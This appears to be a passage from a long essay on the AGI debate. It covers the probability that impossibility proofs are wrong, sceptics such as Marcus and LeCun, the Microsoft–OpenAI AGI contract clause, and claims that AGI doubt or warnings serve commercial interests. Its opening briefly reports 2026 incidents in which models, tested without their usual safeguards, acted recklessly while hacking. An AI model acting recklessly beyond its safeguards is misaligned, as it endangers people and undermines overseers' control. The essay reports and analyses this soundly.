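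The incidents are much weaker evidence about takeover. The models were running without their usual safeguards, in tests where their task was to hack something. In the four cases from its own tests, Anthropic found recklessness but no attempt at concealment. In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Archer (2026) accordingly denies that AIs are going rogue but adds that they still pose risks. Whether LeCun or Anthropic has the better explanation doesn't matter for the first premise, because neither says the models had to be AGIs to do what they did.

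### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose that only an AGI could cause a catastrophe, so that a proof that AGI is impossible would rule one out. Someone who finds such a proof convincing might still be mistaken. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) works out the implications of this possibility of error. Its main example is the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth, which physicists had dismissed as extremely improbable.

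Let *C* mean that the catastrophe happens and *S* that the argument against it is sound. The rules of probability give

$$P(C) = P(S)\,P(C \mid S) + P(\text{not } S)\,P(C \mid \text{not } S).$$

The symbol | means "given that". An expert who calls a catastrophe impossible has told us only that $P(C \mid S)$ is zero, and not the value of the second term in the sum.

Imagine a reader who is 95% sure that Landgrebe and Smith's proof is sound, and who would put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% if it weren't. For this reader,

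$$P(C) = 0.95 \times 0 + 0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.005,$$

or 0.5%. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, that is as bad, on average, as 40 million certain deaths.

It is easy to be less than 95% sure of the argument, because it has five steps before its conclusion, and someone who was 99% sure of each, independently of the others, would be about 95% sure of them all. Few people should be 99% sure of the step from non-ergodicity to the lack of an adequate model. But a flaw in the proof wouldn't mean that anyone will build an AGI, so the 10% chance of disaster has to allow for other obstacles. For example, there could be a 50% chance that somebody builds one and a 20% chance that it then ends in disaster.

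The result depends heavily on both numbers:

| Confidence in the proof | Risk if the proof fails: 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.2% | 2% | 10% |
| 95% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 99.9% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.05% |

Ord and colleagues give examples of experts who were confident and wrong. In the 19th century Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. This was far too low, partly because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which produces heat. In 1954 American scientists expected their Castle Bravo bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

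A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. Five years after an American collider started running, two researchers noticed a gap in its safety case. The case used the Earth's survival as evidence, but this evidence was weaker than it looked because people could only ever observe a planet that had survived. After correcting for this, they still estimated the risk at below one in a trillion a year.

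Sceptics can reduce the remaining risk by finding a second, independent argument, because both arguments would then have to fail. The other impossibility arguments don't help much. Lucas thought machines could outdo people in nearly all respects, so his argument offers little reassurance. The Ingenia theorem is about imitating human behaviour, and a machine could be dangerous without doing that. A sceptic would do better to look for independent reasons why a very capable machine would be controllable.

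### Tiny probabilities and the cost of caution

A sceptic can reply that this way of reasoning would justify almost any precaution. Philosophers call the problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger threatens to kill a billion people by magic unless a passer-by hands over their wallet. The threat is almost certainly empty, but if the stranger makes it large enough, multiplying the stakes by the probability will always favour handing over the wallet.

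Ord and colleagues consider a similar objection, that nobody can prove dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answer that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. The risks don't cancel out for AI, because there is a plausible route to disaster from building it and no equally plausible one from not building it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

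Sceptics don't have to accept Hubinger's figure of 0.5%, since he expects superintelligence. But 0.5% isn't a tiny risk, since few people would board a plane with that chance of crashing.

A stronger objection is that slowing AI down could delay new medicines, and the deaths of people waiting for them would matter as much as deaths in a disaster. The formula also applies to benefits, because if the impossibility proof might be wrong, AGI might be possible and turn out well. The 95% and 10% used in the formula are made up. The formula is therefore a good reason not to treat the risk as zero and to take easy precautions, such as keeping test models off the internet. Whether it justifies halting research depends on how large the risk is and how much a halt would reduce it.

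### Rutherford and perpetual motion

People who worry about AI often cite Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of nuclear power. On 11 September 1933 Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, called hopes of getting power from atoms "the merest moonshine". The next day, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, used the story against people who think superhuman AI is centuries away. He argued that an expert may call something impossible only hours before somebody else sees how to do it.

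Szilard's idea took a day, but building on it took much longer. He demonstrated fission in uranium in March 1939, and the first atomic bomb exploded in 1945, nearly twelve years after he had the idea. Almost nobody knew during those years that the world needed the time.

The bigger problem is that people remember the denials that failed. Scientists said that nobody would build a perpetual motion machine, and nobody has. Mathematicians said that nobody would square the circle with a ruler and compass, and later proved it. Without a list of all such statements, including the correct ones, we can't use Rutherford's mistake to estimate how often experts are wrong. Russell didn't claim that the story proved anything about AI.

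Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to perpetual motion. They admit that technology sceptics have been wrong before, for example about space flight, but say that their own case is mathematical. This is the right kind of comparison because it draws attention to what a denial is based on. Physicists reject perpetual motion because it would break laws, such as the conservation of energy, that have passed every test for well over a century. Rutherford dismissed atomic power because nobody knew how to get useful power out of atoms. As Rapaport noticed, Landgrebe and Smith's case depends on the mathematics that people know at present, so it is more like Rutherford's than like the case against perpetual motion.

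### Doubting AGI and worrying about AI

How capable AI is and whether it is good for people are separate questions. Morris (2026), who was also lead author of the DeepMind levels, proposes *VET*, a framework that sorts public statements about AI by whether the speaker sees AI as good or bad, how well they think it works, and how they expect it to develop. Several prominent sceptics think that AI both works badly and is dangerous.

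In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Marcus dismisses the idea that AI will wipe out humanity by 2030. He expects superintelligence eventually, but says he has never seen a convincing account of how it would kill everyone. He has also complained that predictions of imminent AGI helped persuade governments to use unreliable AI in war, which he fears could lead to thousands or even millions of unnecessary deaths. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he also lists cybercrime, misinformation and deepfake pornography as present harms. He calls for far more safety work now, because he thinks even a decade or two would be a short time to prepare.

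The artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, calls the evidence that AGI is coming "flimsy" and the machines "hopelessly stupid". He thinks one of the biggest risks of AGI comes from believing in it, because people then trust brittle systems with decisions those systems can't handle. He also complains that people at AGI conferences will discuss how to stop an AGI from controlling society, but find it too political to ask whether AI companies might do so.

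"Hopelessly stupid" was already doubtful in October 2025 and is plainly wrong about the systems that have since solved famous problems in mathematics. But his point about trust doesn't depend on it. People who see a system do brilliantly at one thing may stop checking its work on another. The danger comes from users thinking a machine can do more than it can. If AGI is impossible and companies keep announcing it, users will overestimate machines even more, so in this respect the impossibility of AGI would make AI *less* safe.

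Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan think much more highly of the technology. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor rejected the picture of AI as something like a separate species, but they also counted electricity and the internet as "normal". In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. They think the speed of the change will depend mainly on people and organisations. For instance, AI might find new drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years unless somebody reformed them.

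They doubt that AI can do open-ended research yet, because expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced in their first tests, but they plan to repeat the tests regularly for early warning if AI begins to automate AI research. Because they expect powerful models to be widely available, they don't want to rely on making every model well behaved. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence.

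This seems sensible, but slow institutions protect people from some dangers better than others. An employer has to reorganise the office before AI can replace the staff, but a criminal can attack that office with AI even if nobody there has adopted it. Resilience matters most for dangers that don't depend on the victim adopting AI, and these also require the least general AI.

LeCun is less worried than any of these sceptics, and his reasons don't depend on AGI being impossible. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reported from Seoul in October that he called an AI takeover science fiction. He said that present AI isn't clever enough to control humanity, and that a machine with superpowers won't appear suddenly because progress will be gradual. He also said that developers can train LLMs not to give dangerous answers, and that with proper safety standards, developing AI is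 safer than building jets.

The first of these reasons covers only present systems. Gradual progress helps if people act on the warnings they get, such as the incidents of 2026. The comparison with jets gives LeCun's argument less support. Flying is safe because investigators study every crash, regulators can ground an aircraft type, and manufacturers must prove that a design is safe before it carries passengers. LeCun himself says that many AI companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity and that their sandboxes leak, so by his own account they have not yet met the condition on which his reassurance depends.

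## Contracts that made AGI a matter of money

Unlike most people who argue about AGI, OpenAI and Microsoft had a financial stake in the question. From July 2019 to April 2026, their agreements made Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology, and later a stream of payments, depend on whether AGI had arrived. People call these terms the AGI clause, though the companies rewrote them more than once.

### A licence for everything short of AGI

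OpenAI was a non-profit when it published its Charter in 2018, and it defined AGI there to explain its mission. A year later it created a for-profit subsidiary and sought computing power. In *Microsoft invests in and partners with OpenAI*, OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft would invest $1 billion. OpenAI would cover its costs by licensing "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them.

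This let OpenAI take an investor's money without selling AGI, which it had promised to everyone. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology, and that the licences were a way to pay for building AGI.

Microsoft may have thought it was giving up little by agreeing to do without AGI, because AGI seemed remote. GeekWire reports that Harry Shum, who led the company's AI research, had visited OpenAI in its early years and "was not able to see any immediate breakthrough in AGI".

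OpenAI's announcement described an AGI as a system that masters more fields than any one person, each to the level of a world expert. It compared this to a tool with the combined skills of "Curie, Turing, and Bach". The contract used a different definition, which became public only in 2026, as a trial exhibit. According to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page agreement repeats the Charter's definition almost word for word. A system could meet that definition by doing office work well and cheaply, without the scientific or musical skill the announcement described.

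The Charter's definition is adequate for a mission statement, but a contract needs a condition that someone can check. The definition leaves open which humans the system must beat and how to count "most" work. Willison (2026) likewise writes in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that an agreement like this needs "something a little more concrete".

### AGI as $100 billion of profit

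In 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion, the companies agreed on a more concrete definition of AGI. Willison quotes a December 2024 report by the technology news site The Information, which had seen documents that OpenAI gave to investors. Under the 2023 agreement, OpenAI would count as having reached AGI only when its systems were able to generate the maximum total profits that its earliest investors could claim, which was about $100 billion according to the documents.

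This is plainly wrong as a definition of intelligence. A narrow program that discovered a few very successful drugs might earn $100 billion, and a machine that could do any job might earn nothing if its owner gave it away. The definition is also harder to apply than it looks, because the reported test was whether OpenAI's systems *could* generate the profits, so the two companies might still have argued about a forecast.

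The contract's definition of AGI makes much more sense as a rule about repayment. OpenAI had capped what investors could earn. The definition placed AGI at the point where OpenAI could pay them that maximum, which protected Microsoft from losing the technology before it had a good chance of getting its money. A model that proved a famous theorem but made no profit would not have counted as AGI.

Microsoft had a definite return in mind. During the lawsuit that Musk brought against OpenAI, his lawyer questioned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, about a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board. According to GeekWire, it projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, about seven times the money. A footnote described a 20% annual increase from 2025. After four such increases the return would be

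$$\$92\text{ billion} \times 1.2^4 \approx \$191\text{ billion}.$$

If the profit threshold rose along with the amount investors could claim, the contract's definition of AGI would have become harder to meet each year, regardless of technical progress. The reports don't establish whether the threshold rose this way.

### The quarrel of 2025

By 2025 AGI no longer looked remote, and the clause had become a threat to Microsoft. OODA Loop's *OpenAI, Microsoft Rift Hinges on How Smart AI Can Get* describes "acrimonious negotiations" over OpenAI's right to limit Microsoft's access to future technology once OpenAI reached AGI. Microsoft was fighting hard to prevent such limits. According to press reports summarised in Slashdot's *What is AGI?*, OpenAI's executives believed they were close to declaring AGI.

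The best evidence that the clause affected anything besides the negotiations concerns an unpublished OpenAI paper on "Five Levels" of general AI. TMCnet's *OpenAI–Microsoft Rift Centers on AGI Trigger Clause* reported that the paper was causing friction with Microsoft. A year earlier, in July 2024, Fortune had reported on a five-level scale that OpenAI used to describe its progress. The levels included AI that helps people invent things and AI that does the work of a whole organisation, but Fortune couldn't tell which level was supposed to be AGI.

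The paper could cause friction because a graded scale makes it harder to name one day on which AGI arrives, and either company could quote OpenAI's own paper for or against declaring AGI. If OpenAI held the paper back for that reason, the contract kept researchers from publishing a measure of how close they were to AGI, which outsiders would have liked to see. But TMCnet's account is second-hand, and friction over the paper doesn't prove that the contract kept it unpublished.

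Nadella's public remarks are harder to interpret. In *Satya Nadella*, an interview by Dwarkesh Patel from February 2025, he called it "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for companies to claim an AGI milestone for themselves. He said the real benchmark was 10% growth in the world economy. Patel pointed out that in a world economy of about $100 trillion, this would mean an extra $10 trillion of output every year. No such growth was in sight, so by Nadella's standard AGI was a long way off and Microsoft's licence was safe.

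That suited Microsoft very well, but Nadella had other reasons to say it. His company sells computing to businesses, and he spent much of the interview explaining that it must not build data centres faster than customers find uses for them. He might have preferred economic growth to benchmark scores as a measure of progress even if no contract mentioned AGI. Both his interests and his apparent convictions gave him reason to make the remark, so we can't tell from it which of them led him to do so.

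### The expert panel

The companies settled in October 2025. In *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. The agreement also changed what would happen afterwards:

- Microsoft kept its rights to models and products through 2032, including those made after AGI.
- Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
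- Its licence would remain exclusive until AGI, as would its position as the only cloud provider selling access to OpenAI's models through an API, the interface that other companies' software uses.
- OpenAI would go on sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026) reports that the early agreements had given Microsoft no rights to OpenAI's technology after AGI, and that the restructuring added such rights and removed the cap on Microsoft's returns. Microsoft also ended up with about 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company and the freedom to pursue AGI without OpenAI. Under the new terms, Microsoft would still have lost money and exclusivity if AGI were declared, but it would have kept the products it had built its business on.

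OpenAI could now start the process but couldn't decide the outcome. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out that the companies had not disclosed the panel's members or criteria, so outsiders couldn't predict the outcome either. When Altman and Nadella appeared on a podcast together, they did not agree on a definition of AGI or a timeline for it.

Expertise alone would not have solved this, because experts disagree. Agüera y Arcas and the four San Diego professors who wrote in *Nature* would presumably have verified AGI at once, while Marcus, Landgrebe and Smith would have refused. Even if the panel were independent of both companies, whoever chose its members would have largely determined the verdict.

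The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* points out that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" that August, two months before his company signed a contract that relied on it. He and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were also promising a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and said they would define what that meant when the time came.

Amazon announced an investment of up to $50 billion in OpenAI on 27 February 2026. The same day, OpenAI (2026) published a *Joint Statement from OpenAI and Microsoft*, which said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it had not changed.

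### The end of the clause

Both became irrelevant two months later, on 27 April, when OpenAI (2026) announced in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* that it would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a fixed total. Microsoft's licence would run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and Microsoft would stop sharing its own revenue with OpenAI. Willison took the quoted words to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied.

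| Terms | Licence rights | Revenue share | Bargaining power | Gained from declaring AGI | Gained from denying it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Microsoft could sell only what fell short of AGI | No link to AGI announced | OpenAI could threaten to withhold its best system, but needed Microsoft's computers | OpenAI | Microsoft |
| 2023, as reported | Stopped at AGI, now defined by about $100 billion of profit | Investors' maximum profits had to be within reach before AGI counted | Moved towards Microsoft, because a scientific success wasn't enough | OpenAI, once the profits were in sight | Microsoft |
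| October 2025, unchanged in February 2026 | Models and products safe to 2032; AGI could end exclusivity and access to research methods | Ended once the panel verified AGI | OpenAI could declare AGI, but the panel had to agree | OpenAI | Microsoft |
| April 2026 | Non-exclusive to 2032 in any case | Through 2030 in any case, up to a cap | AGI gave neither side any | Neither | Neither |

A rough calculation shows how much could have depended on the panel. Quartz (2026) cites a source who told CNBC that OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, a rate the April agreement left unchanged. OpenAI had projected revenue of $100 billion for 2027, according to the forum post *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI*. If the projection came true and the rate applied to all of it, the payment for that year would be

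$$0.20 \times \$100\text{ billion} = \$20\text{ billion},$$

or about $55 million a day. Under the October terms, a panel that verified AGI at the start of 2027 would have saved OpenAI the whole $20 billion, and one that took an extra three months to make up its mind would have cost it $5 billion. Microsoft's loss would have been somewhat smaller than OpenAI's gain. It owned about 27% of OpenAI, so roughly $5.4 billion of the money saved would have belonged to it as a shareholder. This is only an illustration, since it rests on a forecast and ignores taxes and the timing of payments.

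OpenAI gave up the chance that the panel would verify AGI and end the payments early, in return for a discount it could count on. *OpenAI to Save $97 Billion Through 2030 in Latest Microsoft Deal* reports that OpenAI might otherwise have owed Microsoft as much as $135 billion. Subtracting the savings leaves $38 billion, which matches the cap that GeekWire mentions. At a rate of 20%, OpenAI would reach the cap after $190 billion of revenue. So on the revenue share alone, the new terms are better for OpenAI unless the panel would have verified AGI before the payments reached $38 billion. Given how little experts agree on about AGI, OpenAI was probably wise to take the discount.

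OpenAI also had reason to simplify its terms with Microsoft because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. An analyst quoted in Associated Press' *Microsoft cuts OpenAI revenue share* (2026) thought the new agreement put it on "a strong path forward" to doing so. Investors would have found it hard to value the company if its largest bills might depend on whether an unnamed panel decided that it had met an unpublished definition of AGI.

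Amazon's deal with OpenAI may also have rewarded a declaration of AGI. Amazon committed only $15 billion of its $50 billion investment at the start. The Standard's *Amazon's US$50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* relayed a report, written during the negotiations, that the other $35 billion would depend on OpenAI going public or reaching an AGI milestone. The final filing lists a public offering as one trigger. According to GeekWire's *How Amazon's $50B OpenAI deal actually works*, a second event would force Amazon to buy the remaining shares within five business days, but the description of that event is redacted.

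Asked about the deal, Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached". GeekWire took this as a sign that the hidden milestone isn't AGI. But his answer doesn't rule out AGI as the milestone, because reaching it would then release $35 billion, not end the deal. Brockman said at the Astra launch that the term no longer had any contractual effect, which is better evidence that the milestone isn't AGI.

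### Four months later

About four months after the clause ended, OpenAI's president, Brockman, claimed that AGI had arrived. The contract may have helped keep OpenAI quiet until then. While the clause was in force, even a casual remark like this from him could have restarted the quarrel with Microsoft or influenced the panel. After April, it no longer carried those risks.

But OpenAI had stood to gain financially from declaring AGI under every version of the clause. By September 2026 a declaration would no longer reduce its payments to Microsoft, so if Brockman had been thinking only of the contract, he would have spoken before April. He also had a new model to present, and a company president is likely to make a grand claim about one in any year. Huang, who wasn't a party to the clause, had announced the arrival of AGI in March, while the clause was still in force.

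So the order of events fits equally well whether the clause kept OpenAI from calling a model AGI in public or made no difference. Messages from before April would help settle this if they showed that OpenAI's leaders called a model AGI among themselves but avoided the word in public.

### The promise to stop competing

The Charter also gives OpenAI a reason to deny that AGI is near, or at least that anyone else is about to build it. An executive who admitted that a careful rival was close would be admitting that OpenAI should probably stop competing and help, as it promised in the Charter. OpenAI would give up much less by saying that nobody is close, that OpenAI is closest, or that the rival isn't careful enough. The Charter leaves all these judgements to OpenAI, which says it will work out the details case by case.

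Altman faced this problem, at least in principle, in February 2026. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* quotes him as calling AGI a "near-term thing". If AGI was near for OpenAI, it was presumably near for the other leading companies too, and OpenAI has kept competing with all of them. OpenAI can answer that the promise applies only if another company is ahead and that none was, though outsiders can't check that very well.

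The promise's status is now unclear. Euronews (2026) reported on 27 April, the day the Microsoft clause ended, that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. The report described new principles in which the company plays down AGI. But the Charter, which contains the promise, was still on OpenAI's website in June. Because the newer principles omit the promise, a rival should not rely on it.

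Three years earlier, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* had named this promise and the cap on investors' returns as two ways of aligning the company's incentives with a good outcome. The cap was meant to keep OpenAI from being tempted to chase unlimited profit and release something catastrophically dangerous. It stopped applying to Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest outside investor, in 2025, and the promise is in doubt.

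Someone who worries more about concentrated power than about a careless race could reasonably want OpenAI to drop the promise and keep competing, though. If the leading companies all joined whichever project was ahead, that project would have no serious competitors. Euronews quotes Altman comparing AGI to a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and saying the answer is for nobody to have the ring.

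### Musk's claim about GPT-4

Musk, who helped found OpenAI and left its board in 2018, tried to use the licence against the company in 2024. He alleged that GPT-4 was already an AGI and that OpenAI was therefore not allowed to license it to Microsoft.

OpenAI generally stood to gain from declaring AGI when it chose to, but a court declaration at Musk's request would have cut off Microsoft, its main partner, while OpenAI still depended on Microsoft's money and computers. Both companies therefore had reason to say that GPT-4 wasn't AGI. Musk had reason to say that it was, since he ran a competing AI company.

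The contract disclosed at the trial would have made Musk's allegation very hard to prove. GPT-4 could write a decent essay and pass many exams, but it didn't outperform people at most paid work, and it could do very little on its own. A looser standard, such as the lowest of DeepMind's levels, would have helped Musk, but the companies had agreed to a stricter definition.

By the time the case reached a jury in Oakland in spring 2026, it had become a dispute about whether OpenAI had betrayed its origins as a charity. The Information observed that hardly anybody in the courtroom discussed AGI directly, although OpenAI's mission depends on it. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jurors that "this isn't a technical case" and barred both sides from going into detail about AGI's risks.

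The jury took two hours to reach a verdict. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the nine jurors found on 18 May that Musk had sued after the three-year time limit, and did not rule on the merits. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. No court has therefore decided whether GPT-4 was an AGI. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but an appeal against this verdict would concern the time limit, not GPT-4's abilities.

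## Who gains from doubt about AGI and who gains from belief in it

The AGI clause gave two companies an exact financial interest in whether AGI had arrived. Others in the debate have interests that are harder to measure, such as research grants, chip sales or their reputations. Both sides use these interests to dismiss their opponents' claims. Some suspect people of denying that AGI is possible to avoid regulation, and others suspect companies of warning about AGI to make their products look powerful.

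### Doubt as a political tool

In 2018, Seth Baum, a researcher at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, examined whether people might deliberately sow doubt about superintelligence, for instance to avoid regulation or protect research funding (as summarised in the institute's *October Newsletter*). Baum distinguishes intellectual scepticism, which aims at a better understanding of the subject, from politicised scepticism, which people voice in public to achieve something else. A statement can be both, since a professor may honestly think superintelligence is impossible and also hope that saying so will prevent regulation.

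Baum's model is the tobacco industry. In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York because they feared that new scientific findings would lead the government to restrict smoking. According to *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), they decided to ask for more evidence instead of attacking the findings directly. As long as the science looked unsettled, they could say it was too early to regulate. Other industries later did the same with acid rain, global warming and toxic chemicals. In a podcast from the Center for Humane Technology, the historian Naomi Oreskes describes how such campaigns delayed regulation and protected profits.

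Baum names three groups that might have a motive to treat superintelligence this way. The first is academics, who fear that another disappointment would cost their field its funding. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI research for the British Science Research Council and found that researchers had not delivered what they promised, and the council slashed its support. Another slump followed in the late 1980s. Researchers who remembered these "AI winters" had good reason to play down talk of human-level machines, because if the public expected such machines and didn't get them, more modest projects would suffer too.

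By 2018 Baum thought this motive had weakened, since AI was succeeding and researchers had no trouble finding jobs. It must be even weaker now, but something like it remains. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning and emeritus professor at Berkeley, calls superintelligence "a science-fiction term" in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview by Cerf (2026). He adds that when such talk dominates the debate, it is very harmful to technological development, among other things, so he openly gives the good of the field as one of his reasons. But he was already objecting to the term "artificial intelligence" in 2019, and an emeritus professor has less to lose from a funding cut than most researchers.

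The second group is public intellectuals, and Baum's example is the psychologist Steven Pinker. Pinker wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody was trying to build an AGI, partly because the concept was "barely coherent". Baum's companion paper, *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018), cites a survey that found 45 such projects, including DeepMind, OpenAI and one at Harvard, Pinker's university. Baum suspects that Pinker settled on his conclusion first and was defending a larger story about human progress, but concedes that nobody has documented Pinker's motives. Pinker may not have known about the projects.

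The third group is companies that want to avoid regulation. Baum mentions Mark Zuckerberg and Eric Schmidt, who had recently been executive chairman of Google's parent company. Both had expressed doubts about superintelligence. Facebook was under pressure at the time over fake news and its influence on elections, so Zuckerberg had a reason to make software look harmless. Baum says this explanation may be just conjecture.

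Baum found only hints of politicised scepticism. Sceptics weren't paying for advertising campaigns, and most argued politely, often in academic journals. One sceptic apologised for quoting a comparison of the philosopher Nick Bostrom to Donald Trump. Only two of the 45 AGI projects dismissed concerns about the risks. Baum also acknowledged that the sceptics might be right, and that regulation might do more harm than good even if they were wrong.

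The comparison with tobacco is weak in one respect, because cigarette companies cast doubt on a danger that scientists could measure in people who already smoked. Nobody can study the effects of a superintelligence that doesn't exist, so a company that stresses the uncertainty may just be describing it correctly. But the situation is worse than it was with tobacco in another respect, because many of the people who know most about advanced AI build it for a living. Baum says it is as if the agronomists who grew tobacco had also studied whether it caused cancer.

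### The claim that warnings are marketing

Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, thinks AI companies have reversed the tobacco industry's strategy of disputing evidence of harm. When Meta and YouTube defended themselves in court in March 2026 against the charge that their products are addictive, their experts answered that the evidence was too weak, much as cigarette companies once did. But AI executives volunteer that their own products might one day wipe out civilisation. Even the nuclear industry, he points out, always played down the risk of catastrophe.

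Kayser-Bril argues that talk of extinction makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggests that only the makers of AI can control the technology. His evidence is mostly about timing. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Musk and some other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them kept to it. By September, the president of the European Commission was repeating a warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed. A few months later, Kayser-Bril writes, the Commission president pushed to weaken much of the Act.

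In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan argues that investors usually want to see how a company will support itself, but this may seem unimportant if the company is building the last invention that people will ever need. He also finds it convenient that forecasts so often put AGI five to twenty years away, which is soon enough to justify investing now but late enough that nobody has to answer for the forecast yet. He says governments are neglecting people whom algorithms already harm, such as warehouse workers under constant surveillance. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) similarly calls the existential-risk thesis a speculation amplified by "a speculative financial bubble".

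O'Sullivan is surely right that belief in AGI attracts investment, since a machine that could do most paid work would earn its owner a fortune. But investors are drawn by what the machine is promised to do, and a company can make that promise without mentioning extinction. Warnings may make a product sound more powerful, but they can also frighten customers and voters, and nobody has shown that they bring in more money than they cost.

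The claim that warnings deflect regulation fits the facts less well. O'Sullivan complains that an American executive order on AI placed its strongest obligations on the developers of the largest models, who had to give the government technical information and show that their models met safety limits. These were largely the same companies that had issued the warnings, so if they meant to escape regulation, they did not succeed.

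The fear is also older than the companies. O'Sullivan himself traces it to the mathematician I. J. Good in the 1960s and to Bostrom's 2014 book, and neither man had an AI product to sell. In a blog post in early 2015, before OpenAI was founded, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Companies can still exploit a fear they didn't invent, but Kayser-Bril offers no documents to show that they planned to, and he thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked. Their failure to keep to the moratorium is weak evidence of bad faith, because someone can sincerely want everyone to stop and still not want to stop alone.

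People who study extreme risks also stand to gain if people believe in AGI. According to a position paper by AlgorithmWatch, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy has put $336 million into AI safety research. That is a lot for a small field, but less than a thousandth of the $500 billion that Marcus estimates investors had bet on scaling. Baum's institute would benefit from more public worry about catastrophes, and AlgorithmWatch from more worry about present harms.

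### Five executives and their interests

The best-known executives in the debate disagree about AGI and its dangers, and most of what they say suits their companies.

| Who | When | Statement | Interest | Effect on the interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | September 2026 | "AGI has arrived", but there is a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030 | Sells chips to AI companies | Both halves serve it |
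| Arthur Mensch, Mistral | June 2026 | AGI is a "poor point concept" | Sells custom AI to businesses, and is behind the American leaders | Serves it |
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | June 2026 | There could be a "big bubble explosion" | Needs investors for an alternative to LLMs | Serves it if they leave LLMs, harms it if they leave AI |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | September 2026 | Companies should slow the improvement of their models | Sells some of the best models | Delays new products, but may protect a lead |
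| Sam Altman, OpenAI | September 2026 | Joined the calls to slow down | The same as Amodei's | The same |

Huang doesn't fit either theory neatly. He encourages belief in AGI and denies that it is dangerous, which is probably the best combination for selling chips. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that he called the warnings "irresponsible" and said he didn't know the motives behind them. He wants companies to answer to existing laws before anyone writes new ones for AI. He also said that safety concerns are legitimate, and his 0% figure applied only to 2030, so his claim is narrower than the headlines suggest.

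Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, contrasts this with Huang's advice a few weeks earlier that companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control. The two statements don't contradict each other. But between them, Amodei called for a slowdown, which made a loss of chip sales more likely, and Huang's tone hardened at about the same time.

Mensch already doubted AGI in April 2024, when he said "I'm a strong atheist. So I don't believe in AGI" (Hogg, 2024, *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI*). In February 2026 he dismissed warnings about extreme risks as mostly "distraction tactics" and said that the real danger was AI's influence on how people think and vote. If AGI were a finish line, customers would want to be with the company that reached it first, so Mistral, which French Tech Journal reports is valued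 at €12 billion, has an obvious reason to deny that AGI is one.

In September he told CNBC that the American safety debate had been "a cover for the negligence" of some competitors. He mentioned that Mistral gives its customers systems for monitoring their AI agents. *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that Mistral has no plans to slow down and has been raising money to train bigger models. Baum had suggested in 2018 that AI companies might praise their own safety and cast doubt on their rivals', as carmakers can.

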